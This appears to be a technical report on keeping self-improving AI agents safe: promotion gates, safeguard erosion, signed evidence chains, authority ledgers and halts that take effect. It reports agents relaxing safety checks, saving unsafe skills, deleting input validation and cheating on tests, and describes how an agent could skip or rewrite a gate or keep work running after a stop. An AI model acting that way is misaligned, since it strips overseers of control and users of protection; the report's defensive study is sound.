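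With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, the owner labels and the password check were each sufficient alone in AppWorld. Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in only 1.6% of traps, compared with 42.2% for the others. Four traps would reveal the smaller figure about 6% of the time. The table shows how five of the rules did in AppWorld over six loops each, starting from a margin of two:

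| The gate accepts a new version if... | Loops that lost protection | Average margin left | Password misuse with a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It solves more tasks and causes no new harm in the round's traps | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It solves more tasks and passes a harm audit of 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more tasks and stays safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
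| Its gain in solved tasks is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Most of the changes the simplest gate accepted were noise. In one loop, it accepted the removal of three safeguards, rejected the deletion of the last one, and then accepted that same deletion in the next round. The resulting agent misused passwords in 47.5% of traps and solved 35% of ordinary tasks, down from 40% with its original harness.

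The large harm audit kept the agents safe under the model they were tested with, but five of its six loops ended with a margin of one. When Qwen3-30B ran those harnesses, it misused passwords in 21% of traps. However, Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so hardly anyone would switch to it for this work. When So and colleagues also tried two stronger models on the harnesses that were still safe under DeepSeek, harnesses from the other gates did only 2.5 percentage points worse than those from the significance test. The evidence that losing margin leads to harm therefore comes mainly from weak models.

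### When deleting a safeguard is a real improvement

The significance test looks best in the table because deleting a safeguard hardly affected task success in AppWorld. It does much worse when safeguards greatly reduce task success. In OpsSim with a limit of three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting them produced a real gain in task success, the only measure that counted, and the agent lost protection in 7 of 12 loops.

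More test tasks made this worse. In an experiment by So and colleagues, one safeguard was a rule to ask an entry's owner before deleting it, and they set this rule to lower task success by about 15 percentage points. With 20 tasks per round, all six harnesses kept the rule under the significance test. With 40, all six lost it, because the gate could detect the gain from dropping it. A developer who enlarges the capability test without protecting the safeguards may make the system less safe.

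The planted deletions show how gates respond but don't measure how often real agents propose such changes. In 18 further loops, a model could rewrite the harness freely. It rarely deleted a safeguard outright, but seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. In three other runs by So and colleagues, GEPA, an existing tool for optimising prompts, kept the password rules word for word. In two of those runs, it also added a separate instruction to log in with the stored details. Qwen3-30B then misused passwords in 2 of 40 traps after one run and 5 of 40 after the other, compared with none of 80 under the original harness.

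The theory behind this is useful but far from exact. Of the 177 predictions that So and colleagues registered, 113 held and 49 failed.

### Removing safeguards one at a time

The fourth rule in the table applies the remedy from the password example to every candidate. With four safeguards and 30 traps for each, it takes 120 extra runs, and testing every pair as well would take another 180. These runs need a sandbox, since a version without one of its safeguards may do real damage. The rule should have kept the margin at two, but the average margin fell to 1.33, presumably because 30 traps are too few to settle borderline cases.

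In AppWorld this gate did not reduce task success. In OpsSim it kept every loop protected by keeping three of the safeguards that reduce task success, which lowered success by 35 percentage points. A developer who sees a loss that large would do better to look for safeguards that reduce success less than to drop the rule. The rule also checks whole safeguards, not their wording, and the model still weakened the password check in all three loops that used the rule and allowed free rewriting.

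A simpler approach is to freeze the safety text so that the agent can't edit it. In OpsSim, freezing only the essential rule kept all six loops protected but lowered task success by 5 points. However, developers can freeze only the text they recognise as safety text, and GEPA's harmful instruction was outside that text.

An operator can notice masked erosion by keeping a list of the safeguards against each fault. The warning sign is a fault with only one safeguard left, or safety text that keeps getting shorter, while measured harm stays flat.

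### Safety that falls while scores rise

In other experiments, measured safety did fall as agents learned from their own work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies agents that save and reuse their experiences. Every 20 steps in a simulated household, the researchers measured how often attacks on the agent succeeded. The success rate rose sharply at first, then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate.

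Once the rate had levelled off, a gate that compared each version only with the last one would have found nothing wrong. It should also compare every candidate with a fixed early version. The sign of this failure is a candidate that beats its predecessor but loses to that baseline. Running three versions on each task instead of two adds half to the cost of testing, and someone has to keep the old version in working order. (This would not have saved the password filter, because versions 37 and 38 both pass.)

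Screening what an agent learns from is not enough to prevent the decline. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reported that models became less safe after training on data they generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers' remedy was a short round of safety training afterwards.

The size of the decline depends heavily on which test cases are counted. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants based on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, which had access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and health records and could rewrite their own policies, memory procedures or tools. The search for test cases selected ones that unchanged copies of the agents passed. In later tests on 720 cases, the self-modified agents failed on safety in 316 and the unchanged copies, because of this selection, in none. Over all 3,435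 cases tried during the search, the self-modified agents failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. Even this may overstate the difference, because the search also favoured cases that the self-modified agents failed.

Across the 720 cases, the share of tasks completed rose from 35.7% to 47.2%, so a gate based on task success would have accepted these changes. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. A monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning stopped 71% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged about 10% of safe ones. It stopped only 55% when the fault was in a tool, because the reasoning can look harmless until the agent runs the tool.

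*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable "skills". Four agents, all running on MiniMax-M2.7, learned from a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks, and their saved skills were then tested on harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones during learning, average harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

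Mao and colleagues then added a check on each skill, both when an agent writes it and when a later task retrieves it. On one of the agents, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% but reduced task completion from 53.3% to 40.7%. A variant that replays harmless tasks before accepting a repaired skill completed 52.0% of tasks, with harm at 5.3%.

A gate can also give false comfort. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano refine small programs for ten rounds. One of their gates ran a security scanner after every round and rejected any change that added a vulnerability. By the scanner's count, no program ended up worse than it began. A second model compared the final code with the original and found hidden security losses in 20.8% of the programs' histories, versus 12.5% without a gate. That increase may well be due to chance, since the percentages fit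 20 and 12 cases out of 96. But the scanner clearly couldn't detect every loss. In one case GPT-5-Nano deleted a function that validated user input, and the scanner had no rule against a missing function.

Chen and colleagues' own gate marks security-critical code and rejects changes that remove it. The gate and their other checks together reduced the hidden losses to 2.1%, but the model completed only 77% of the requested changes.

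Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) worry in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a system that edits how it learns could keep behaving well while corrections have less and less effect on it. Behavioural tests would miss this change. One of their proposals is to give each new version the same batch of corrections and check whether the batch changes it less than it changed the version before. The test would need a separate training run for every candidate, and the case for it is so far mostly theoretical.

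### Changes that are safe alone

Two additions can also be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one update adds Bob to a group that may read any bank account known to the agent, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. With both updates in place, Bob can read the account.

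Zhang and colleagues looked for such pairs in agents based on Qwen3-32B, with no attacker involved. They kept only pairs in which each update was safe and useful by itself. The updates were unsafe together in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on another and 19 of 1,243 on a third. These rates, from 1.5% to 18%, vary too much to support a general estimate. Zhang and colleagues also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe.

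A gate that tests one change at a time tests the second update with the first already installed. It can catch a failure caused by combining the two, but only if some test task uses both. On the first benchmark, a method that re-tested the whole harness after each update still let through 6 of the 22 failures. Developers who test several changes in parallel against the same incumbent and then merge them lack even this protection. They should put the merged version through the gate again, which requires one more full test per merge.

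The number of combinations soon becomes too large to check them all. If the agent's prompts, memory and tools contain ten items each, there are 1,300 ways to combine two or three items from different components, and each new item adds 120. With a hundred items each, there are over a million, and each new item adds 10,200. Zhang and colleagues instead predict which combinations are risky and check them just before the agent acts. On the first benchmark, this method let through 2 of the 22 failures, checked about a third of the agent's actions and added 33 seconds per task. If an incident disappears when an operator reverses either of two changes alone, an interaction between them may be the cause.

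### Tests that wear out

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was long a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the full set, though the other 362 probably have fewer faults because the audit covered only difficult problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

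Suppose a gate relied on this score, and the faulty tests rejected every solution except the official one. A model that solved all 500 problems with its own solutions would score at most 83.6%. A gate with a pass mark of 85% would admit only models that reproduced some official solutions, most likely from memory. A non-regression rule has a similar bias, because a better model that had not seen the official solutions could score lower than an incumbent that had.

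Operators can tell that a test has lost its value when people find correct work among the failures, or when scores rise on the test but not on new tasks of the same kind. The developer should then retire the test. New tasks take a lot of work to write and check. Their scores also aren't comparable with the old ones, so the developer has to run the incumbent and the early baseline on the new test too.

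Cheating makes a score ambiguous even when the tasks are sound. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three conflicting horizons, depending on how it scored cheating. If a gate's limit fell between them, the same model would pass or fail depending on the scoring method.

The same thing can happen with a simple success rate. Suppose version 41 solves 55 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 25. It scores 55% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success and 69% if the developer drops the tasks where it cheated. Against an incumbent that scored 60% honestly, version 41 fails under the first rule and passes under the other two.

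The cautious way to score cheating depends on what the gate is for. When a gate tests for improvement, cheating should count as failure, or the pipeline will select for it. But when a high score triggers extra safeguards, cheating should count as success, because counting it as failure could make a dangerous model look too weak to need them. The developer has to choose the scoring rule before the candidate arrives and should also set a separate limit on cheating. This approach requires people or trusted tools to review the transcripts, and it will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that didn't need them.

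A test also loses its value once models recognise it as a test. The sign is that models behave differently in tests than in use, especially if the gap grows with each version. Tasks based on records of real work are harder to recognise, but they take time to prepare and may contain private data.

### Auditing accepted changes at random

The countermeasures so far each detect a kind of failure that somebody has thought of. To find other failures, reviewers can reverse a random sample of accepted changes, one at a time, in a copy of the system and see what else each change affected. The agent must not be able to predict which changes they will pick.

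If reviewers examine a random 10% of accepted changes, they have a 10% chance of picking any particular bad one. With 22 bad changes, their chance of picking at least one reaches 90%. If they find nothing wrong with 20 randomly chosen changes, up to about 14% of all accepted changes could still be bad, at 95% confidence. Random audits can therefore reveal a gate that errs often but will probably miss a single bad change, so reviewers should examine every change that removes or rewrites a safeguard, whether or not it is sampled.

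The audit mainly takes up skilled reviewers' time. If a thorough review takes a day, 20 of them take one person about a month. Because the audit comes after promotion, reviewers who find a bad change also have to check the later versions built on it.

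## Preventing the system from skipping or rewriting the gate

Random audits can find a gate that gives wrong results, but every gate described so far also depends on the agent being unable to bypass it. That isn't safe to assume when AI writes most of the code. Suppose the production servers load whatever model is in a certain folder. A research agent that can write to the folder can promote version 41 without any tests, and one that can edit the pass mark can lower it until version 41 passes. An agent might do either by accident while tidying up a release script.

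### Who proposes, who decides and who promotes

The basic defence is to have different parties build models and approve them, each with different permissions. The builder, meaning the research agent and the staff who work with it, can only submit candidates. A separate service runs the gate and decides whether to promote them. Only that service holds the promotion credential, normally a secret signing key, and the production servers load only models with its signature. If the agent puts an unsigned model in the production folder, the servers won't load it.

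*Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-lived agents, treats models, tools and human operators as untrusted proposers. Evaluators sign evidence but cannot promote anything. The promotion service checks each proposal under the permissions in force before the change, so a proposal cannot authorise itself. If an agent submits a single change that lowers the pass mark from 409 tasks to 400 and promotes a version that solved 402, the service applies the old mark and the version fails.

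Separating the roles is useless if one party controls two of them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard against software tampering, lists the case of a person who can approve their own changes through a robot account they control. This could easily happen in an AI pipeline. If version 37 writes a change from one account and reviews it from another, the log shows two parties even though the same model, with the same blind spots, did both jobs.

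Requiring two different signing keys doesn't stop a system from approving its own proposal if it holds both keys. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool for recording what agents do, rejects an approval signed with the proposer's key, but leaves it to the developer to ensure that different parties hold the two keys. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) instead judge independence by who ultimately controls each approver, so even ten approvals don't count if they come from certifiers that the candidate controls.

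### What software companies already do

Attackers have long tampered with software after it leaves the programmer and before it reaches the user. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers compromised the system that built the program and added malicious behaviour to every build. In another attack, hackers redirected Linux Mint's users to a modified disk image. Its packages were all signed, but nothing verified the image as a whole.

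*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to protect the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may perform each one, and which files should pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. Before installing the program, the user's computer checks that the right parties performed every step, that each step used exactly the files it should have received, and that the layout has not expired. The paper's own analysis of past attacks found that its in-toto deployments could address between 83% and 100% of those attacks.

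SLSA grades how hard it is to forge the record of a build. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, also covers the writing and review of source code (SLSA, 2025). At the highest build level, user-defined build steps must not be able to access the signing key. A training run is such a step, since the agent may have written its code, so the training job must have no access to the key that certifies the finished model.

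### The chain for one candidate

For version 41, a full chain of evidence would look like this:

| Link | What it contains | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | A hash of the weights, harness and settings | The agent submits one version for testing and promotes another |
| Signed test record | The fingerprint, the test set and every result, signed by the test service | The agent writes its own results |
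| Rule version | A hash of the pass rule | Someone lowers the pass mark and nobody can tell which mark applied |
| Verdict | Accept, refuse or hold, signed by the gate, with hashes of the evidence | The servers act on a message that anyone could have sent |
| Single-use permission | One fingerprint, one destination and an expiry time | An old approval puts a withdrawn version back into use |
| Tamper-evident log | All of the above, in order | Someone deletes nine failed attempts and keeps the tenth |

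A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, such as the 256 bits that SHA-256 produces. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the string, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash has to cover everything that affects behaviour. SLSA describes an attack on a build system that reuses a compiled file whenever the source file's hash matches. The attacker compiles the login code with a setting that makes every check succeed, and later builds reuse the sabotaged file because the source has not changed. Similarly, a hash of the weights alone would not distinguish version 38 from version 37 in the password example from the last section, because the weights were the same and version 38 lacked only a filter in the harness.

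SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a format for signed verdicts, with fields for the hash of the item tested, the verifier's identity, the time, the evidence used and the result. The format requires the address of the rule applied, but not a hash of the rule's contents. A gate for a pipeline that can change itself should require both, because an agent that can edit the file at that address can change the rule that earlier verdicts appear to be based on.

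The permission should work only once, and only while the verdict is still relevant. Suppose version 41 beats version 37 on Monday, another team's candidate replaces version 37 on Tuesday, and version 41 comes up for promotion on Wednesday. Its verdict is genuine but shows only that version 41 beats a model no longer in use. Under the rule in *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), a proposal takes effect only if the current verifier accepts it and everything it depends on is still current when the service admits it. The service would therefore refuse version 41 until someone had compared it with the new incumbent. An update to an unrelated part of the system would not invalidate the verdict.

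A log becomes tamper-evident when each entry includes the previous entry's hash: hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁). If somebody alters entry 12, its hash changes and so does every later one. An agent that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the developer should regularly send the latest hash to a system outside the agent's reach. The chain also can't reveal an attempt that nobody recorded, so the test service can write a numbered entry before it gives the candidate any tasks, much as Wu and colleagues open a numbered attempt before they see results.

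### When the version tested is not the version promoted

SLSA also describes an attacker who gets a colleague to approve a harmless change and then edits it before submitting. The remedy is to cancel the approval whenever the change is modified. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, does this by recording a person's approval as a hash of the exact bytes they read. If an agent edits the file afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.

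In an AI pipeline, the mismatch will usually have an innocent cause. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. If they test version 41 at full precision and compress it afterwards, the fingerprint changes and the servers should refuse the compressed copy. An engineer in a hurry will want an exception, but in-toto's records could prove only that the copy came from version 41, not that it still behaves the same way. The developer should therefore test the exact files that the servers will load.

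Exceptions are dangerous even when they look harmless. In another of SLSA's examples, a company requires two people to review every change except those to documentation, which it identifies by the file ending ".md". An attacker hides a malicious program in a file called help.md. This is worse for AI agents because developers often keep an agent's instructions and saved skills in .md files, so an exemption for documentation could let the agent rewrite its own instructions without review.

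Many systems also have more than one way to put a version into production. In *NovaFabric* (2026), a later paper on the recording tool, promoting a version directly into production is forbidden by default. Since version 0.107, every other route has passed through the same gate, with one exception. An operator may return to an older version without a new check if the log shows that it was once in production. This makes sense when speed matters, but the older version may have been withdrawn because it was dangerous, so developers should mark such versions as ineligible for this exception.

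Frequent changes add to the pressure to skip the gate. SLSA calculates that if a team merges 60 changes an hour, each version of the code is current for only about a minute, which is too short to review the next change against it. It suggests collecting approved changes in a separate branch and merging them together. The combined version then has to go through the gate again, like any other merge.

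This chain protects against tampering only if the service that signs the records is secure. SLSA's highest build level does not cover a compromised build platform, and in July OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. The gate and its keys should therefore be kept on separate machines that run as little software as possible.

### Release gates written before the feature

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (July 2026) applies similar ideas to an agent that can change its own rules. Its author, Deepak Soni, built an open system called Antahkarana that runs agents and controls what they do. Before an agent acts, a component called the control ring checks a risk score and the type of action. If it allows the action, it issues a single-use token for that action. The parts of the system that act on the world reject any action without a matching, unexpired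 token.

Soni writes the acceptance tests for each new capability before building it, which stops the programmer or the agent from fitting the tests to what they have built. Each test has to make a claim that a measurement could disprove, such as "no reachable state bypasses the ring", and a computer has to be able to decide the result. The whole suite runs after every change, so a new feature can't pass if it breaks an old guarantee. The suite grew from 122 tests to 563 as the system developed.

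Six rules, which Soni calls standing invariants, have to hold through every release:

- Every action goes through the control ring.
- The system may make its policy stricter on its own, but only a person can make it looser.
- Every decision goes into a hash-chained log, including decisions by people.
- The control system works with hashes of content, so it need not hold sensitive data.
- A capability adds no cost until someone uses it.
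- The tests for a capability exist before the capability does.

Soni also sets a build order in which the system may propose changes to its policy only after it can reconstruct past decisions, resist attacks, learn without loosening its own limits, stop any agent in a fleet and keep customers' data apart. In the attack test, a seven-billion-parameter model drafted actions while reading text containing planted malicious instructions. The control ring blocked all 432 attacks. If the attacks were independent, that rules out a failure rate above about 0.7% for attacks of the same kind.

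### How the system may change its own policy

The system's *write surface*, meaning everything it can change, consists only of policy rules. It proposes changes in a small language that can express things like a new threshold or a newly blocked category, but not changes to the tests, the limits on learning or the verifier. This is better than letting it propose anything and filtering out the bad proposals, because a filter can be fooled. It works only if the system has no other way to make changes, since an agent with a command line on the same machine could bypass the language.

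Each proposal then goes through a fixed series of checks. The pipeline reruns the attack test and a comparison of missed detections and false alarms under the proposed policy. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the pipeline closes the proposal if that prediction is wrong. A proposal that passes takes effect automatically if it is stricter than the current policy, but a person has to merge it if it is looser. The pipeline determines whether it is stricter or looser from the policies, regardless of what the proposer claims.

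In the demonstration, some near misses led the system to propose lowering its risk-score threshold for notifying a person from 0.80 to 0.59. The lower threshold was stricter, so the change took effect without human approval.

### Checking every state, and checking the checker

To show that nothing bypasses the ring, Soni modelled the coordination logic as a set of states and the steps between them. Each state records details such as whether a token exists, whether an agent has already used it and whether a supervisor has paused the agent. A program starts from the initial state, follows every possible step and checks the rules in each state it reaches. In all 291 reachable states, every action had a valid token, no token worked twice and no agent acted after a supervisor had paused or killed it.

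A checker with a bug might report success whatever it examined. Soni therefore also gave it versions of the model that he had broken on purpose. It had to find the fault in each and return the shortest sequence of steps that led to it:

| What the broken model allows | Steps to the failure |
|---|---|
| An action without going through the ring | 4 |
| An action after a pause or kill order | 8 |
| A second use of the same token | 5 |

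The checker caught all three. These tests run with the rest of the suite, so the suite would fail if a later edit made the checker useless. Any developer with an automatic gate could test it the same way with little effort, by regularly submitting candidates it should refuse, since the gate is faulty if any of them pass.

The paper describes this check for only three of the six core rules, with one broken model for each. The three don't include the rule that the system may only tighten its policy, although that rule is the most important one for a system that edits its policy.

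A correct model is also no help if the real code behaves differently. Soni therefore replays records of what the code did (traces) through the model, and the build fails if the model does not permit a recorded step. The model accepted a million synthetic traces and rejected one that Soni had built to bypass the ring. Because the million traces were legal by construction, they mainly show that the model is not too strict. Replaying traces from real use would be more informative but would still miss any action the code did not record. The monitors in the live system only sample events, so they could miss it too.

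### The small-model result

A later release lets the system improve its abilities as well as its policy. The gate for these improvements adopts a change only if the change brings a strict, verified gain and passes the attack tests. The system can't edit these criteria, and it must be able to undo any adopted change in one step. The gate also ignores the model's own confidence and doesn't rely on outdated tests alone. Soni checked these rules on all 72 combinations of inputs that the gate can receive, and the checker caught five more broken models.

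On real hardware, a small model's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70% after the gate accepted a strategy the system had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. On tasks that a capable model could already do, the gate accepted no candidates.

A gain of 50 percentage points is large, but the paper does not give the number of questions. If there were ten, the model would have gone from two right answers to seven. Even if it still got the original two right, five new right answers are the fewest that can pass a one-sided sign test at the 5% level, so that would be modest evidence of a real gain. The refusal of the overconfident candidate is less impressive than it sounds, because the gate does not use confidence in its decision. A candidate that had memorised the answers would be a harder test.

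The controls added 0.021 milliseconds to each request, an overhead of 0.008% on the roughly 270 milliseconds the model itself took. Soni calls this "effectively free", but the figure covers only the checks on each request. It excludes the tests of each candidate and the time people spend reviewing looser policies, which make up most of a promotion gate's overhead.

### What the paper establishes

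Soni is the paper's only author and produced all the results with his own test suite, which he acknowledges is the paper's fundamental limitation. He plans a public challenge for outside attackers and a long deployment with limits fixed beforehand, but had completed neither when he wrote the paper. The code is open, so others can repeat the checks, but this would only confirm the results. Someone other than Soni still has to examine whether the model describes the code correctly.

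The core rules held unchanged through six further releases. This is encouraging, but the same person wrote the rules, the features and the tests, so we can't tell how well the method would work in a company where a product team wants a feature that the rules forbid.

The more serious limit is that the 291 states describe only the coordination logic. The risk score comes from a learned component that those states don't cover. If the score for a harmful action is too low, the ring allows the action, issues a valid token and logs everything correctly, without breaking any rule. Similarly, a promotion gate with a perfect token system would still promote a deceptive model that had passed its tests. The paper therefore gives decent evidence that its method stops an agent from bypassing a gate, but very little about whether the gate's judgements are right.

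### Whether tightening can always be recognised

For simple policies, a gate can check automatically that a change doesn't loosen the policy. Let A(P) be the set of actions that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is at least as strict as P if P already allowed everything P′ allows, written A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Blocking another category of actions never adds to the set, and neither does lowering the score at which the system blocks an action. If a change newly blocks some actions and newly permits others, neither set contains the other, and a cautious gate should send the change to a person. For arbitrary programs, no algorithm can always decide whether one set contains the other, for the reasons given in the section on certification. This is another reason to keep the write surface small.

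Similarly, *NovaFabric* lets one person strengthen a protection in its own settings but requires a second approver to relax one. It counts any changed reference to a policy as relaxing, presumably because the software has no general way to tell which policy is stricter. Developers should likewise treat every change as relaxing a protection unless a program can show otherwise.

The effect of a threshold depends on the component that produces the score. Suppose the system lowers its blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 while someone installs a new scorer that gives every action half its old score. An action that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.45 and passes. The system allows more actions than before, even though the policy file looks stricter. Any change to the scorer should therefore need human approval, even if no threshold changes.

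Weakening is even harder to detect in instructions written in ordinary language, because a program has no simple ordering that ranks "confirm the account where appropriate" as weaker than "confirm the account". In the experiments on masked erosion, free rewriting tended to weaken such instructions.

A stricter policy can also be less safe, so developers should check the effects of tightening one. If a developer blocks an agent's approved password store, the agent may start keeping passwords in its notes. Lowering the threshold for notifications gives reviewers more to read. If risk scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 would raise the share of actions flagged from 20% to 41%, and reviewers might start approving them unread. A stricter promotion gate keeps the current version in use for longer. If version 37 has a security hole that version 41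 fixes, refusing version 41 leaves the hole open.

### Whether a system that only tightens ends up refusing useful work

Because every automatic change tightens the gate, changes that each look minor can together block most useful actions. If each tightening blocks 2% of the useful actions that the last one left, 50 of them leave only 36%. The small losses of safety in the last section add up in the same way, but in the opposite direction.

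Soni's pipeline guards against this by comparing false alarms under the old and new policies. In an earlier test on three sets of recorded cases, the system reduced missed detections from between 50% and 67% to zero without raising any false alarms. Because the check applies to the whole policy each time, small losses on the recorded kinds of work can't easily accumulate. But the records contain only past work, so a policy that passes the check may still block most of a new kind of task.

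An attacker could also exploit the automatic rule. In Soni's tests, misleading evidence could not make the system propose a change outside its policy language. But an attacker who staged convincing near misses might still get it to propose one legitimate restriction after another until the system was useless. This would do much less harm than a stolen credential, though users of a paralysed system will push to have the controls switched off.

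A developer can keep the automatic rule and limit the damage. Each tightening could expire after, say, 30 days unless a person renewed it. Expiry would only return the system to a policy that people had already approved. A restriction added as an urgent security fix should instead stay until somebody lifts it. The developer should also track how many ordinary tasks the system completes under the current policy compared with the last one a person reviewed.

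### Keeping authority from multiplying

Soni's tokens control individual actions. Zhu and Wang consider a system that creates several successors, each of which passes its own check. Suppose version 37 may spend 100 units of money and run in one place at a time. If it produces two approved successors and each inherits its permissions, together they can spend 200 units and run in two places, even though nobody approved those higher limits.

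In one design, a ledger outside the agents' control tracks a single limit on authority that all live versions share. If version 37 has used 30 of 100 units, its successors have to share the remaining 70. When one version replaces another, the ledger shuts out the old one and activates the new one in a single step, so a crash can't leave both active. Withdrawing a version's authority also cuts off all its descendants, including any that were offline at the time.

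Rolling back to an old version creates a new ledger entry, even if the files are identical. The rollback does not reset the amount of money spent or restore revoked permissions. This rule is stricter than *NovaFabric*'s exception for older versions and safer for a system that can trigger its own rollback. Without it, an agent that had used up its allowance could reset it by restoring an earlier copy of itself.

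Zhu and Wang prove that the ledger has these properties, provided that every protected action passes through it, nobody can forge its records, and it has a record of every descendant. In small tests, the prototype made the expected decision in all 32 cases, each run in two ways. A separate checker accepted all 64 records and rejected 28 that Zhu and Wang had deliberately corrupted. The design also withstood 16 simulated crashes and 32 runs with competing requests. When they connected it to one modified agent from each of two existing self-modifying systems, it made the same 32 decisions.

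That is sound evidence for the logic of the design, but not yet for a working product. The prototype relies on a fixed list of who controls which approver and does not check real signatures, so it could not stop an agent from impersonating an approver. Zhu and Wang state their assumptions more precisely than Soni does, but Soni has at least some measurements on a model that improved. The two designs work well together because a token for each action does not limit how many versions can request tokens, and a ledger of versions reveals little about whether a particular action is wise. Both work only if there is no other route to the production servers, so a developer who adopts either should hire people to look for one.

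## Building a halt that takes effect

A promotion gate can keep version 41 of a model off the production servers, but it can't stop the model from doing harm during a test. Suppose the model is probing the company's network and has started a scanning program in the background, copied a password into a shared folder, launched a training job on another cluster and submitted version 42 to the gate. A halt may reach only some of these, so the developer needs to know what each kind of halt leaves running.

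### What each kind of stop leaves running

| What the developer stops | How | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Refuse to run the model for this job | The scanning program and the training job |
| The surrounding process | Shut down the virtual machine | The training job on the other cluster |
| Credentials and network access | Cancel passwords and keys, close connections | Any work that needs neither |
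| Promotion | Freeze version 42 at the gate | Everything already running, including versions in production |
| Copies and jobs elsewhere | Find each one and stop it separately | Any that nobody has found |

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. Refusing to run the model breaks this loop, so the agent can't make new decisions. But a scanning program that the agent has already started no longer needs the model. A few lines of ordinary code can search a network or copy files for days.

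Shutting down the virtual machine ends the scan, but it also erases the machine's memory, which investigators may need. It can also interrupt work partway through, for example when half of a database's records are in a new format. The developer should therefore start with the stops that are easy to undo: refusing model output, closing the network and freezing promotion. It can then save a copy of the machine's memory before shutting the machine down. Cancelling the password may not be enough if another system has already accepted it, because that system may keep the session open until the session expires.

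Some commands that sound like a halt let work in progress finish. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for running evaluations, "cancel" ends a task, while "drain" prevents new test samples from starting but lets the current ones finish, according to the institute's *Control Channel*. "Pause" also lets current samples continue unless the operator adds an option that holds them immediately. Draining is useful before maintenance, but if version 41 is attacking the network in a sample with an hour left to run, draining lets the attack continue for that hour.

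A developer also has to choose how much to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes both a wide stop and a narrow one. When staff tried out a model trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company later restored limited access and added a monitor that can pause a single session until the user has examined it and chosen to let the model continue. A false alarm then interrupts only one session, but a user who wants the task finished may be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

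A halt prevents further changes without reversing earlier ones. The developer also needs a rollback if other people or systems depend on something that the stopped system changed. If version 41 is only a candidate and its sandbox held, deleting it is enough. If version 41 is already the incumbent, a halt leaves the company without a coding model until the developer restores version 37. If version 42 has trained on examples that version 41 wrote, its training also has to go back to a state saved before it used them. A leaked password has to be replaced, because a rollback can't undo the leak.

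### How Control Room stops a job

OpenAI's *Control Room*, an announcement from 9 November 2026, describes a central service that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop their model output. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the software that does it is an inference engine. The procedure, as Raj describes it, has five steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives a unique identifier. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, it must have an approved safety case.
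2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has authorisation, and runs the model only if it does.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the job's identifier.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

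Researchers can also order a stop, according to the Indian technology site CIOL. One identifier covers all the models and engines that a job uses, so a single request cuts them all off. However, the research process around the model may keep running. Control Room therefore provides only the stop in the top row of the table, and version 41's scanning program would keep running after it. OpenAI still needs sandboxes and network controls for the rest.

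A similar system should also prevent a stopped job from registering again. Many research jobs restart automatically after a failure, so a stopped job could get a new identifier within a minute. The developer can prevent this by suspending the job's safety case along with its identifier.

### Why the check sits in the inference engine

OpenAI put the stop function in the engines rather than asking every research team to add one to its own code. Raj reports that the company considered the teams' code unsuitable for critical protections because it is decentralised and changes often. The engines have far fewer code paths, and every request for model output has to go through an engine.

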